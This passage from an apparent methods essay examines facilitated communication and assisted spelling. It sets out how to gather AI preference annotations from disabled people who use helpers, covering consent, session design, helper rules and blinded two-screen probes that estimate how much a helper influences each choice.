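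Supporters can also point to people who no longer need a helper. Tito Mukhopadhyay went on to write and type on his own. His mother estimates that about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have done so. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who works with spellers, says that a handful of the couple of hundred he has met can type independently. These people prove that some autistic people who do not speak can write, but not that everyone else's spelling is authentic or that the training produced the skill. After about a year of FC, one of the Finnish boys began to read and write a little, but Saloviita and colleagues could not say whether FC had contributed.

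Jaswal also led the 2020 study that supporters cite most often. Nine experienced letterboard users wore head-mounted eye trackers while they spelled on a board that an assistant held. They pointed quickly and accurately, and often looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it. Their timing resembled that of fluent typists, for instance in how they paused between words. Jaswal's team argued that people waiting for a cue for each letter could not have spelled like this.

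The eye movements are good evidence that the spellers weren't jabbing at random while someone moved the board under their fingers. They are less useful for deciding who chose the words, because the assistant knew the questions and a speller following a cue would also look at the letter before pointing to it. Saloviita and colleagues describe an FC user in an earlier eye-tracking study whose gaze had a loose but significant relationship to where he pointed, but who failed the message-passing tasks. Jaswal's team could have settled much of the argument by asking the same nine people about something the assistant had not seen.

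### The dispute in 2026

Professional bodies have mostly sided with the critics. Hemsley and colleagues counted at least 19 professional and disability organizations that had warned against FC. They did their review for the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which in 2018 told its members not to use FC and advised against the Rapid Prompting Method.

Assisted spelling has gained political support. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed Bonker and another speller to a federal autism panel. In April 2026 the panel passed a resolution that used some of Bonker's wording and called "robust" communication programs essential for autistic people. In New York, supporters want a law guaranteeing the right to use assisted spelling. In March they attacked a state senator after she added language to a disability bill that would limit payments to "verified" methods.

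Specialists also still disagree. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026), Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, describes how he came to accept assisted communication. He first encountered FC at a conference in 1991, so unfamiliarity with its history does not explain his view. *Facilitated spelling* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) criticizes both extremes and calls for rigorous research.

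That is a reasonable request for the letterboard methods, and Woolgar's blinded tests may provide some of the missing evidence. If some spellers pass, there will be good reason to believe their messages, and researchers can study how they differ from other spellers. Until then, anyone who wants to use assisted spelling as a record of what somebody thinks has to show that the person wrote it. A family may decide that an uncertain conversation is better than none, but that does not excuse a developer who trains a model on the answers, because an answer of unknown authorship is not reliable evidence about the annotator.

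### Aids that people operate themselves

None of this applies to communication aids that the user controls alone. Shane's center in Boston fits people with switches that respond to a wink, a raised eyebrow or a puff of breath. In the Frontline film, he says no one is too physically disabled to communicate. A man who selects letters with such a switch writes his own message, even if someone else mounted the switch on his wheelchair.

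Who is writing depends on whether the helper can affect the selection while it is happening, and the equipment alone does not show this. Some people point to a letterboard on a table without anyone touching or prompting them, while others type on an expensive tablet that a parent holds and moves. A developer who visits a session can learn a lot by asking the helper to put the board on a stand, move out of sight and stop talking.

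KFF Health News reports that Noah Simmons, a 17-year-old speller, seemed in control while his mother held the board and encouraged him, but often got lost when she stopped doing either. He may need the encouragement to concentrate, or he may depend on it to find the letters. Only a test in which she keeps helping him but doesn't know the question could distinguish between these explanations.

Slow or unusual communication is therefore a poor reason to reject an annotator. Someone who takes a minute to select "A" with an eyebrow switch gives better evidence of their own preference than someone who points to it immediately while a facilitator holds their wrist.

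### A facilitator's confidence and a preference pair

A facilitator can influence a preference choice more easily than a typed conversation, because choosing between two cards takes one small push, while typing a false sentence takes dozens. Typed words can also reveal the facilitator's influence, as the newspaper did in Finland, but the answer "Reply B" contains no such clue.

Checking for consistency and agreement would not reveal this, because a facilitator with steady preferences raises both. The resulting data could look much better than HF4ATS.

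Asking facilitators whether the annotator made the choice does not help. The staff in Wheeler's study had seen clients type whole paragraphs, and most of Burgess's students gave all the credit to a woman who did not know the answers. In all three of Wegner and colleagues' experiments with a partner, the correlation between how much credit people gave the partner and how little they had relied on their own knowledge was close to zero. A facilitator who is certain that the annotator chose reply B may be right, but that certainty is not evidence. Developers need a trial in which the facilitator does not know which reply is which.

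## Setting up a session that needs less help

A helper has fewer chances to change an annotator's answers when the annotator needs less help, and how much help they need depends partly on how the session is set up. *The psychosocial impact of eye-gaze assistive technology on everyday life* describes interviews with 34 Swedish adults who control a computer with their eyes. Eighteen of them answered through an assistant or relative. Nearly all the interviews took place by telephone, which suits people who can speak. Some of the 18 might have managed alone with a few large answer buttons on a screen.

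### Who gets invited

Developers usually reach supported annotators through a service or a family, which often refuses on their behalf. Firman, Bigham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies of who takes part in research and why in *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research for Adults With Intellectual Disabilities*. In one of them, an Australian study of falls, researchers approached 68 older adults with intellectual disabilities, and just over 40% of the caregivers declined for the person. Some gave practical reasons such as illness, but others believed that the person had nothing valuable to contribute. In an American survey of 390 people caring for an adult with Down syndrome, 14% would not ask the person about joining a study, most often because they assumed the person would not be interested.

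Sometimes that assumption is right. When an Irish team telephoned potential participants, many were not interested, and others had no relative to go with them. But in American surveys, adults with intellectual disabilities were keener to take part than other people predicted, and ethics committee members underestimated their interest the most. They also saw more harm in withholding the opportunity than their families and friends did. The 101 adults in those surveys had already agreed to answer questions, so they were probably keener than average. Even so, asking the person directly is much better than relying on a caregiver's guess.

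Gatekeepers can also skew a sample without refusing anyone outright. Many Swedish municipalities run a yearly survey of people who use disability services, which collected about 38,000 answers in 2022. For *Experiences of participation in people with intellectual disability*, Öhrvall, Wennberg and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with 13 people who had answered the survey and interviewed eight professionals. Some of the professionals admitted that they sometimes excluded people too quickly, before giving them a chance to answer.

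Researchers also screen out people who need support. A review of English health research that Firman and colleagues describe found that nearly 78% of the studies excluded people with intellectual disabilities. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, a study of how people with cognitive impairment use generative AI, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had doctors screen patients partly on their ability to communicate. Caregivers, half of them doctors, spoke for 14 of the 45 participants, including all 11 with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues rightly present these accounts as observations of how the patients used AI, not as the patients' own experiences, so the views of the most severely impaired users remain unknown.

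A developer can ask a service to give the same accessible invitation to everyone who meets written criteria, instead of asking staff to suggest suitable people. The invitation should include a way to reply directly. One Australian team hoped to recruit 1,000 people but found only 265, even after doubling the time allowed, and most of those joined after the team started telephoning. The developer should also log how many people were eligible, how many received an invitation, and who made the decision when someone declined. If a manager invites only 12 of 30 residents, the other 18 opinions are lost, but the log will show that they are missing.

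### Consent and the right to stop

In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision and others help them understand it, think it over and communicate it. A guardian, by contrast, decides for the person. The British guidance that Firman and colleagues summarize requires researchers to presume that an adult can decide unless there is proof otherwise, and to offer support such as adapted materials. The rules differ between countries, so a developer has to check who can legally consent.

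Researchers often test whether people understand a consent form, and pass rates vary widely. In one American study, 75 of 133 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities correctly answered all six questions about the project. In a British study, only 5 of 85 adults with mild disabilities met the standard for consent, and neither shorter sections nor photographs improved their scores. Another American team gave 21 people a conventional form, an easy-read version and a conversation. The group's understanding improved, but only two people had passed by the end.

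Much of this variation probably comes from the tests. All 85 people in the British study could indicate a choice, and 69% understood what effect it would have. Risks seem especially hard to explain, since about half of the larger American sample had difficulty naming any. Comparing two chatbot replies carries few risks, so the check can focus on what the annotator will do, who will see the answers, and whether refusing will affect his support. "What will we do today?" is a better check than "Do you understand?", which people can answer yes to without understanding.

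One conversation may not be enough to explain consent. Researchers who held workshops on consent with seven British men found that it helped to return to the same ideas, use real examples and let the men learn from one another. The men knew they could refuse to take part, but couldn't explain why and had little idea what would happen if they did. An annotator may therefore need to practice refusing. The interviewer can put a stop card within his reach, ask him to use it once, and stop when he does.

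The annotator should be able to stop by touching the card, without the helper's agreement. The interviewer then puts the replies away immediately, doesn't ask for a reason, and pays the annotator in full. Pushing the tablet away or turning from the table should have the same effect. The interviewer can ask later whether the annotator wanted to rest or to finish.

*The Person Experiences Interview Survey Administration Manual (PEIS)* (Beasley, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to interviewing people with intellectual and developmental disabilities about mental health services. It recommends stopping when someone is upset, helping them to calm down and planning another visit if necessary. This is considerate, but interviewers who book another visit automatically could treat a refusal as a postponement.

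Even if the law requires a representative's signature, the annotator still has to agree. In the Australian falls study, caregivers completed the consent process for 15 of the 40 participants, and those 15 did not engage with the researcher at all. This might be defensible for a study that only observes people, but someone who will not engage with the interviewer cannot be expected to judge pairs. Agreement also needs renewing. *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which researchers asked people with dementia for spoken consent each time they collected data. A developer should also tell annotators the deadline for withdrawing earlier answers, because deleting answers from a file is much easier than removing their effect from a trained model.

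### Choosing the helper

For the Swedish survey, municipalities can use a question assistant who plays no part in the respondent's daily support. The assistant sets up the device and may explain the questions. One professional told Öhrvall and colleagues that people might be less honest if the assistant worked in her unit, because the answers could be sensitive. Other professionals suspected that relatives, staff or stronger residents had manipulated some answers. Respondents also cared about privacy, and one disliked the idea of everyone hearing their answers.

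These are opinions. Öhrvall and colleagues did not compare answers given with an independent assistant to answers given with staff, so their study doesn't show how much the arrangement increases honesty. The case for using an independent assistant is strongest when a reply concerns the care itself.

An outsider also has a serious disadvantage, because he may misunderstand the annotator or have to guess if the annotator's speech is unclear or he uses his own signs. Some people in Sweden wanted help from someone they knew, which the professionals described as an undesirable but sometimes necessary compromise.

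An independent interviewer and someone who knows the annotator can often share the work. The interviewer presents the replies and records the choice, while a sister or familiar care worker only repeats what the annotator says or signs, which she can do without seeing the replies. Before the first session, the interviewer can visit the annotator to learn how he shows "yes", "no" and "stop", and can load the answers into his communication aid if he has one. A project still needs several such interviewers rather than one who visits every home.

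Beasley and colleagues recommend having a caregiver or other supporter present, but leave the decision to the person, the interviewer and the caregiver together, and accept that some people will prefer to be alone. A supporter helps in their interview partly by jogging the person's memory, since the questions cover the past year. But an annotator comparing two replies has everything he needs in front of him, so it makes sense for him to start with only the interviewer and call someone in if he wants company or help. The interviewer should ask him in private whether he wants anyone there, because it is hard to ask a mother to leave while she is listening.

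### Answer choices and pictures

Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022), in *The adaptation of self-report measures*, reviewed 49 studies on adapting questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities. They collected 74 recommendations and rated their confidence in each. Few received the highest rating, and many of the rest came from professional experience rather than experiments.

Some of the best-supported advice is to limit the number of answer options. Rating scales should have no more than three points for people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, and no more than five for people with borderline to mild ones. Yes-no questions can work even for some people with severe disabilities. In *Assisted Cycling in Non-Ambulant Adults with Cerebral Palsy*, one participant could not give reliable graded answers, so the researchers offered "yes", "no" and "unknown" instead.

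A short list of answers can frustrate people who have more to say. One person found the Swedish choices of "yes", "no" and "sometimes" too few, because a bad spell did not justify a "no" when things were mostly fine. Kooijmans and colleagues have high confidence in asking the question in two steps. After a yes, for example, the interviewer asks, "A little or a lot?" The annotator gives a more precise answer without facing more than two options at a time.

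They are equally confident about including a "don't know" option, because people who do not understand a question may otherwise answer at random. Beasley and colleagues include it on their form but tell interviewers to try hard to get a different response first. That is reasonable, because a person may only need more time or may be afraid of being wrong. But they also list not wanting to talk about the subject as a possible reason for answering "don't know", and repeated prompting would override that wish. For a preference pair, one offer of more time is enough.

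The evidence for pictures is weaker. Kooijmans and colleagues found broad support for them, but the pictures differed so much between studies that it is unclear which kinds help whom. Unfamiliar symbols can also confuse people. In the Swedish focus groups, one person liked the pictures and the read-aloud function, while another found that many pictures made it harder to know what to answer. Developers should test the symbols with a few annotators before using them.

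Pictures belong on the answer cards, not on the replies, unless the product will also show them in its replies. Adding a drawing to reply A but not to reply B changes what the annotator is comparing. Beasley and colleagues print satisfied answers in green with a thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones in red. This suits a rating, but the cards for two competing replies should look alike.

### Talking Mats

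Talking Mats lets people express opinions by placing pictures on a mat. The interviewer names a topic and hands over one picture at a time, and the person places each one under a scale that might run from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. The pictures stay in view, so the person can look back at earlier answers and change them.

Murphy and Cameron (2008), in *The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability*, tested Talking Mats with 48 people at four levels of comprehension. They judged that 30 used it effectively, mostly those who understood more, and scores on every measure of communication were higher than with each person's usual method. The other 18 would have needed something else.

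The trial by Bångsbo and colleagues was more rigorous and less encouraging. It randomly assigned 101 people with dementia to discuss their home care using either Talking Mats or ordinary conversation. The two groups felt equally involved and satisfied. Both gave high ratings, which left little room for improvement, and the same staff held both kinds of conversation, so habits they learned with the mats may have carried over into the ordinary conversations. Few staff had much practice with the mats. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* describes an earlier study of 18 people with dementia in which discussions with the mats were more satisfying, but the carers felt significantly more involved than the people with dementia did.

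Someone can also feel involved and enjoy moving the cards, yet place the same reply somewhere else next week. The mats don't remove the helper's influence either, because people can only place the pictures that somebody brought. For preference data, I would treat the mats as a promising answer format that each project has to test, not as protection against influence. Vlot-van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues (2018) offer a model for such testing in *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities*. They adjusted three health questionnaires with co-researchers who had intellectual disabilities, then examined how suitable and reliable the new versions were.

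### Read-aloud and self-run sessions

A tablet can read both replies in the same voice, without the warmth or boredom an interviewer might show. It can also let the annotator answer unobserved. *Screening for Substance Use Disorder among Incarcerated Men* describes a room with 25 computers where two research assistants logged people in and helped with the machines, but did not interpret questions or watch anyone answer. The coordinator in HF4ATS could have followed the same rule, at least after explaining the task.

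*Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) may avert socially desirable responses about infant feeding* reports on 80 mothers who listened to recorded questions and answered on a computer. The interview took about 26 minutes, whether the mothers had finished primary or secondary school. Seventy percent had no problems, and 11 of the other 24 asked for help. The prison project team left out audio because earlier respondents had complained that it slowed them down. An optional read-aloud button should suit both groups.

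Some people will not use a computer alone. *Domestic and sexual violence against patients with severe mental illness* describes a national crime survey in which people could type their answers to sensitive questions on a laptop so that the interviewer couldn't see them. About 70% of those eligible did so. If annotators who dislike computers also prefer different replies from other annotators, a tablet-only project would miss their preferences.

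None of these three surveys was designed for people with intellectual disabilities or dementia. Most of the Swedish focus group members had used the digital version of their survey and found it easy, but people who had given up on it would not have been in the groups. One participant said a touchscreen is difficult for someone who cannot see where to press, and suggested physical buttons. The experienced interviewees in *Methods and approaches for enhancing communication with people with moderate-to-severe dementia* favored photographs, symbols and objects for learning the opinions of people in that group. A text reply has no obvious equivalent in these forms, so some of these people may be able to judge voices or images but not explanations.

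### Shorter sessions

Beasley and colleagues suggest splitting an interview into two or three shorter sessions if necessary. Kramer, Dean and colleagues, in *Collaboration With Researchers With Intellectual/Developmental Disabilities*, describe two projects that kept meetings to an hour, one of them because its members with disabilities preferred it. Neither source tested whether shorter sessions made answers more consistent. A developer can check by recording each pair's position in the session and seeing whether later answers are less stable.

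Extra visits take time, and some people drop out. One of Kramer's groups planned five meetings and needed nine. In the Swedish dementia trial, 24% of participants did not complete the questions after the second visit and 35% did not after the third, partly because of failing health. Feedback might persuade others to return, since nobody in the Swedish focus groups remembered hearing the survey results, and some doubted there was any point in answering again.

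Kramer's group also had members answer a poll about each survey question before discussing it, so that every view was recorded. Annotators who share a room should likewise all choose before anyone talks about the pair.

### One reply or two

Kooijmans and colleagues advise, with moderate confidence, against questions that contain direct comparisons. An annotator who cannot say which of two replies is easier may still be able to say whether a given reply is easy.

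When the annotator answers yes or no to each reply separately, many pairs no longer have a winner. Suppose he says yes to 80% of replies. If his answers to the two replies in a pair are unrelated, he will say yes to both in 64% of pairs and no to both in 4%, so only 32% will show which reply he prefers. With a three-point scale, if he answers "good" half the time, "so-so" 30% of the time and "bad" 20%, the share of pairs with a winner rises to 62%. His standards may also shift between the first reply and the last, which matters less when he sees the two replies in a pair together.

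Rating each reply separately shows the developer when both are bad, which a forced choice hides. A mat or a row of trays can give some information about both how good each reply is and which is better. The annotator puts reply A under "good", "so-so" or "bad", then does the same with reply B, and both stay in view. If the replies land in different places, the developer can rank them without having asked for a comparison. If they land in the same place, the interviewer can ask, "Is one better, or are they the same?"

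Practice pairs can show which format to use. If an annotator cannot choose between a plain sentence and one full of words he doesn't know, the interviewer should switch to single replies for the rest of the session.

### The helper's brief

The helper needs the rules before the session, preferably on one page and with a short rehearsal.

| The helper may | The helper may not |
|---|---|
| Adjust glasses, hearing aids, seating or a communication aid before the replies appear | Touch the annotator, the cards or the screen while he chooses |
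| Ask the interviewer to explain a word or repeat both replies | Explain what is useful about one reply |
| Repeat the annotator's exact words or signs | Say what he means or what he usually likes |
| Point out that he seems tired or upset | Persuade him to go on after he has stopped |
| Say "take your time" before he answers | Praise, laugh or sigh after he answers |

Under these rules, an annotator who needs someone to hold his arm while he chooses can take part only if someone separately checks who is choosing.

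The interviewer needs a script too. Kooijmans and colleagues recommend standard wording for when a question has to be rephrased. For a preference pair, each version should pass the swap test. Even good manuals can contain leading prompts. One prompt in the manual by Beasley and colleagues begins, "It sounds like this really worked well for you", before asking for a choice. If the interviewer has misread the person, this wording suggests the wrong answer.

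"No preference" and "do not understand" need separate cards because the first suggests that the replies are equally good or bad for this person, while the second suggests that the text or the question needs changing. To avoid presenting too many cards at once, the interviewer can first ask whether the annotator understood both replies, and offer "this one", "this one" or "the same" only if the answer is yes.

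The helper's seat depends on the kind of help they give. Someone there for company can sit behind the annotator, where he cannot look to them for approval. A sign interpreter has to face him, so the replies should go on a small easel facing away from the interpreter. The interviewer, who can see both replies, should look at the form while the annotator decides.

Beasley and colleagues have interviewers record who gave support, whether anyone else was present and which questions caused difficulty. For preference data, the interviewer should note the help given separately for each pair, since a sister may interpret the annotator's answer on one pair and stay silent for the other seven.

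### A sample half-hour

The following example plan is for one annotator, one interviewer and, if the annotator wants one, a helper. Nobody has tested it, and the timings should change after a pilot.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The interviewer arranges the seats, checks the equipment and reminds the helper of the rules. |
| 3–7 | The interviewer explains the task. The annotator says or shows what he will do, and tries the stop card. |
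| 7–10 | He practices on one pair with an obvious difference and one with two identical texts. |
| 10–17 | He judges four pairs, which the tablet reads aloud in random order. |
| 17–20 | He takes a break, and the interviewer asks whether he wants to continue. |
| 20–27 | He judges four more pairs. |
| 27–30 | He says how it went, receives his pay and decides whether he wants to come back. |

This allows 1 minute and 45 seconds per pair. At 150 words a minute, the tablet can read two 40-word replies twice in just over a minute, which leaves about 40 seconds for the choice. With replies of 120 words each, two readings would take more than three minutes, and he could judge only about two pairs in each block. Any items that check whether the choices are his own would also count toward the eight.

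At this pace, 3,000 judgments would take 375 sessions, or 25 for each of fifteen annotators, which is a lot to ask. The plan is more realistic for comparing two versions of a product. If the same fifteen people came four times each, they would provide 480 judgments.

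## Checking whether a recorded choice is the annotator's own

The half-hour plan allows for eight pairs, and a developer can use one or two of them to check who is choosing. Most checks need only a spreadsheet or a camera, but each misses some cases.

| Check | What a good result suggests | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair | Someone has a steady reason for the choice | The steady reason is the helper's |
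| Repeat it with left and right swapped | The choice follows the reply and not its position | A helper who favors the same reply both times |
| Include a pair with an obvious answer | Someone understood the task | Only the helper understood it |
| Repeat pairs with another helper, or none | The choice does not depend on who is helping | A taste that both helpers share |
| Have the helper choose privately beforehand | If the two often disagree, the helper is not imposing a taste on every pair | Steering on some of the pairs |
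| Code a video of the session | The helper gave no visible or audible cue | Pressure or signals that the camera missed |

### Consistent answers from a consistent helper

An annotator who guesses on every pair can look consistent if his helper has firm opinions. If a facilitator who likes long replies pushes him to the longer one 60% of the time and he guesses on the rest, he ends up with the longer reply in 80% of pairs, and with the same reply both times in 68% of repeats. If the developer numbers the two replies in each pair at random, that gives a kappa of 0.36. Gao and colleagues report that no adult with an intellectual disability in HF4ATS reached that figure, although these annotators tapped their own choices.

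Swapping the sides helps to separate position bias from guessing only if the developer does it on every repeat. In HF4ATS the order was random each time, so someone who always tapped the right-hand text and someone who guessed would both have chosen the same text again about half the time. With a swap on every repeat, someone who always taps the right-hand text never chooses the same text twice, while someone who guesses still does about half the time. Swapping does not detect the influence of a facilitator who favors long replies, because the facilitator would favor the same text on either side.

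Pairs in which one reply is obviously better have the same weakness. A developer might pair a clear answer about cancelling an appointment with a jumble of unrelated words. If the annotator chooses the jumble several times, something is wrong with the task, the cards or the way he expresses a choice. But correct choices may be the helper's, since she can read both replies too.

### Changing the helper

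An annotator's answers can change between sessions even when the helper stays the same, so a change that coincides with a new helper doesn't by itself show that either helper caused it. Saloviita and colleagues repeated some of their picture tests, and one child gave a different wrong answer to every item with another facilitator a week later. A second child did the same after three weeks with the same facilitator. A developer therefore needs repeats with the same helper as a baseline, and should check whether agreement between sessions drops further when the helper changes.

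Removing the helper is worth trying with any annotator who might manage alone. If his choices stay the same, the developer can stop worrying about the helper's influence on those pairs. If they change, the annotator may have escaped that influence or lost an explanation he needed.

A developer can learn more from helpers' private choices when there are two helpers. Suppose an annotator's sister and a care worker each judge all the pairs alone before any session, and a coin toss decides which of them attends each time. If the annotator's choices match his sister's on 75% of pairs when she attends and on 60% when the care worker attends, her presence probably affects his choices, since shared taste would raise both figures. With one helper and no such comparison, it is hard to tell whether 75% agreement comes from the helper's influence or from shared taste.

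Having the helper judge pairs privately makes her form opinions about pairs she might otherwise have ignored. Collecting her choices several days before the annotator judges, mixed with pairs the annotator will never see, should reduce this problem.

### What a recording can show

Video is most useful for showing that an annotator did not make a real choice, because someone who never looked at or listened to the replies cannot have compared them. In Finland, a researcher secretly turned the children's paper keyboards face down while the facilitators had their eyes closed. Two of the nine children turned the keyboard back over, and the other seven went on "typing" on the blank side.

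Having coders predict the annotator's choices from the helper's behavior is a better test than having them list her nods and touches. The developer can crop the annotator out of the video, stop each clip just before he moves, and ask coders to guess which side he will choose. If they are right clearly more than half the time, the helper's behavior contains information about the answer. This does not prove that she steered him, because she may only be following his gaze, but it calls for a closer test. If the coders do no better than chance, she may still have used pressure that nobody could see.

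Sensors can pick up movements too small for a camera. For *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021), Faure, Legou and Gepner attached accelerometers to the index fingers of a deaf, autistic 17-year-old and his facilitator. He typed alone and with her supporting his hand, forearm or elbow. Even when she supported his hand, his finger usually started moving before hers. When she held him further from the hand, he typed more slowly and her finger more often didn't detectably move. Faure and colleagues conclude that he wrote the messages, or at least co-wrote them.

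The measurements make it unlikely that the facilitator simply dragged his finger from key to key. But she asked the questions herself, so she knew what a sensible answer would be, and he could have moved first in response to a cue from her. She could also have allowed some movements and resisted others. The recordings show who started a movement but not who chose the letter, and they come from only one pair of people.

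### Two screens and two coin tosses

In all these checks, the helper knows what the annotator is looking at. Hemsley and colleagues say the gold standard for finding out who is communicating is to shield each person from what the other has seen. The message-passing tests of facilitated communication worked this way. In 72 of the Finnish reading trials, the child and the facilitator saw different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the typed answers.

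The version below adapts this to preference pairs. It is a proposal, and no published trial of it seems to exist.

1. Some days before the session, the helper privately marks the better reply in each probe pair.
2. In the session, the annotator and the helper each have a screen that the other cannot see. If a tablet reads the replies aloud, the annotator wears headphones.
3. For each probe, the computer tosses one coin to decide which reply is on the left of the annotator's screen, and a second coin for the helper's screen.
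4. The annotator chooses left or right, and the helper assists as usual.
5. The developer counts how often he chose the side where the helper's favorite appeared on *her* screen.

If he makes his own choices, the coin toss for her screen has nothing to do with them, and the sides match half the time. This holds even if he shares her taste, always picks the right-hand reply or guesses. If she decides a share h of the answers by side, those all match, along with half of the rest:

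$$P(\text{match}) = h + \frac{1-h}{2}$$

Doubling the observed match rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives an estimate of h.

The two coins are needed because, if the computer always showed the helper the opposite order, an annotator who disagreed with her about every reply would choose her preferred side every time. He would look completely controlled even though he was choosing independently.

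If the sides match on 28 of 40 probes, the match rate is 0.70 and the estimate of h is 0.40, meaning that the helper decided about two answers in five. The standard error of the match rate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, or about 0.072. That puts the 95% interval at about 0.56 to 0.84 for the match rate and about 0.12 to 0.68 for h. Without any influence, 28 or more matches would occur in about one of every 120 sets of 40 probes. This is good evidence that the helper influenced the answers, but the interval for h is too wide to show how much.

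Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many probes, or 160.

| Probes | Matches | 95% interval for h |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.00 to 0.80 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| 80 | 56 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 160 | 112 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| 640 | 448 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

An estimate of zero helper influence is just as imprecise. With 20 matches in 40 probes, the interval around zero runs from about −0.31 to 0.31, so the helper could still be deciding three answers in ten. To get the upper limit down to 0.10, a developer would need about 385 probes, with half of them matching.

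At two probes per session, 160 probes would take one annotator 80 sessions, which is impractical. Setting the two orders independently on every pair gives eight probes per half-hour session, so 160 take 20 sessions. It also protects the data, because a helper who pushes towards the side where she sees her favorite reply ends up pushing towards each reply equally often, which adds random error instead of bias.

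The developer can also pool the annotators whom one helper assists, but the pooled figure is an average. An h of 0.40 could mean that the helper decides two in five answers for each of ten annotators, or that she decides every answer for four of them and none for the other six. The second possibility is realistic, because when the Finnish children named pictures, some typed something from the facilitator's picture every time and others never did.

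An h of zero does not show that the annotator has a preference, because a guesser also gets zero. Pairs with one sensible reply and one obvious jumble can test for a preference. For these pairs, the computer should always reverse the order on the helper's screen, since both people ought to agree about the right answer. An annotator who picks the sensible reply on his own screen in at least nine of ten such pairs is very probably choosing for himself, because a guesser would do so only about 1% of the time. If the helper is choosing the side, the annotator will keep picking the jumble.

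### Influence through words

A helper can steer a choice without favoring a side. If she says, "Phoning is easier for you," the annotator finds the reply about phoning on his own screen and picks it, whichever side it is on. These choices match her preferred side only half the time, so h stays near zero even if she talks him into every answer.

To catch this, the two screens have to differ in content. In a second kind of probe, one reply tells him to cancel the appointment by phone and the other tells him to use the website. Both are sound on his screen. On hers, a coin toss decides which one contains a serious mistake, such as advice to cancel the day after the appointment. She will almost certainly favor the other reply, so the developer doesn't have to ask which she prefers. If she has no influence, he picks the reply that looks sound on her screen half the time, even if he prefers one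 way of canceling, and the same formula applies. The left-right order is also set independently on each screen, so any push to one side cancels out, leaving only the influence of what she says about the content.

This probe probably exaggerates the problem, because a helper who normally keeps quiet may speak up when she thinks the annotator is about to follow bad advice. The probe also needs new pairs for each helper, since one who had seen the sound version with another annotator would recognize the planted mistake. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a critical blog post about an FC experiment, points out that blinding facilitators works only if they never see the test items. The left-right probe doesn't have this problem, because a helper who already knows the replies still can't know their order on the annotator's screen.

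Neither probe detects coaching from before the session. A mother who has told her son for years that he likes friendly people may have shaped every answer he gives, whichever helper or screen he uses. At some point this stops being a helper effect, since everyone gets some of their tastes from their family.

### Is it fair to test people this way?

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Perspective*, make a detailed case against relying on message-passing tests. Besides raising the familiar worry about anxiety, they argue that researchers who blame the facilitator for a failed test have presumed the person incompetent. They call this "epistemological violence", meaning harm done by treating a prejudiced interpretation as knowledge. The objection remains current, and the 2026 issue of *Autism Spectrum News* that opens with Prizant's article also includes "Why Message-Passing Tests Are Unethical".

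Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* gives another reason to distrust simple tests. In the 1960s and 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed that African American children whom researchers had judged linguistically deprived did well on more suitable tests. People who have never had a reliable way to communicate might likewise fail a task that seems easy to everyone else. But the lab acknowledges that message-passing tests have shown that assistants can influence answers.

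This argument is a good reason not to infer what someone understands from a failed naming test. It is much weaker against the two-screen probe, where the annotator does exactly what he does on every other pair and only the helper's screen differs. If the task is too strange or stressful for him to express a choice, his ordinary answers have the same problem and shouldn't go into the dataset either. Anxiety alone wouldn't produce a high match rate, since an anxious person who guesses matches half the time. Stress could make him lean on the helper more than usual, though, which is a reason to run probes in ordinary sessions.

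Earlier researchers made testing less strange in different ways. *Analysis of Who's Doing the Pointing* describes a classroom study in which the facilitator started wearing sunglasses a week before the test. The students were used to the glasses by the time she put cardboard inside them to block her view. In another study, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, 23 people worked in their usual setting with facilitators of their choice and no apparatus. The tester showed and named a familiar object in a picture while the facilitator was out of the room. None of the participants could then name the object accurately with the facilitator's help. For preference pairs, the second screen could be present for several sessions before any orders differ.

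Saloviita and colleagues also agreed to stop whenever the child or the facilitator seemed tense or uncomfortable, and they stopped several times. A developer should adopt that rule and report how many sessions ended early, because the people who stop may differ from those who finish.

Being tested can still feel insulting, especially to people who have faced doubt all their lives. The developer can reduce the insult by checking every helper in the project and explaining to annotators that the check is on the help they receive. David Amaral, a psychiatry researcher at the University of California, Davis, defends such tests in The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. He thinks some autistic people may benefit from facilitated communication, and he regards message passing as "a very reasonable strategy" for learning whose communication is independent. On that view,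 a test can help annotators as well as exclude them, because passing gives them evidence to show doubters.

### Telling the helper or not

In the consented version, the helper and the annotator know that some pairs are probes, but not which ones. The developer might tell the helper, "On some pairs, the order or the wording on your screen will be different from his. We do this with every helper, and we won't say when." The annotator gets a simpler explanation, preferably while the helper is out of the room: "Sometimes we check that the choice is yours and not your helper's."

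A helper who has been warned about probes may behave better than usual. This is a benefit if probes could appear in any session, because she then has a reason to be careful in all of them. The warning is also unlikely to hide influence she is unaware of, since people in the Harvard experiments still answered from their own knowledge after watching a film debunking FC.

The unannounced version better shows what helpers do when they feel unobserved, but it deceives someone who is doing the project a favor. The helper might be a mother who learns afterwards that her screen didn't match the annotator's, or a care worker who fears for her job. The Finnish study fell between the two versions. The families knew it was testing whether FC worked, but the facilitators didn't know that their pictures differed from the children's.

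For most projects, the version that helpers consent to is good enough. An unannounced probe is justifiable only if warning helpers would spoil the measurement, such as in a study of how common deliberate steering is. It would need approval from an ethics committee, an explanation to the helper soon afterwards and a chance for her to withdraw her results. In either version, the developer should not share individual results with the helper's employer.

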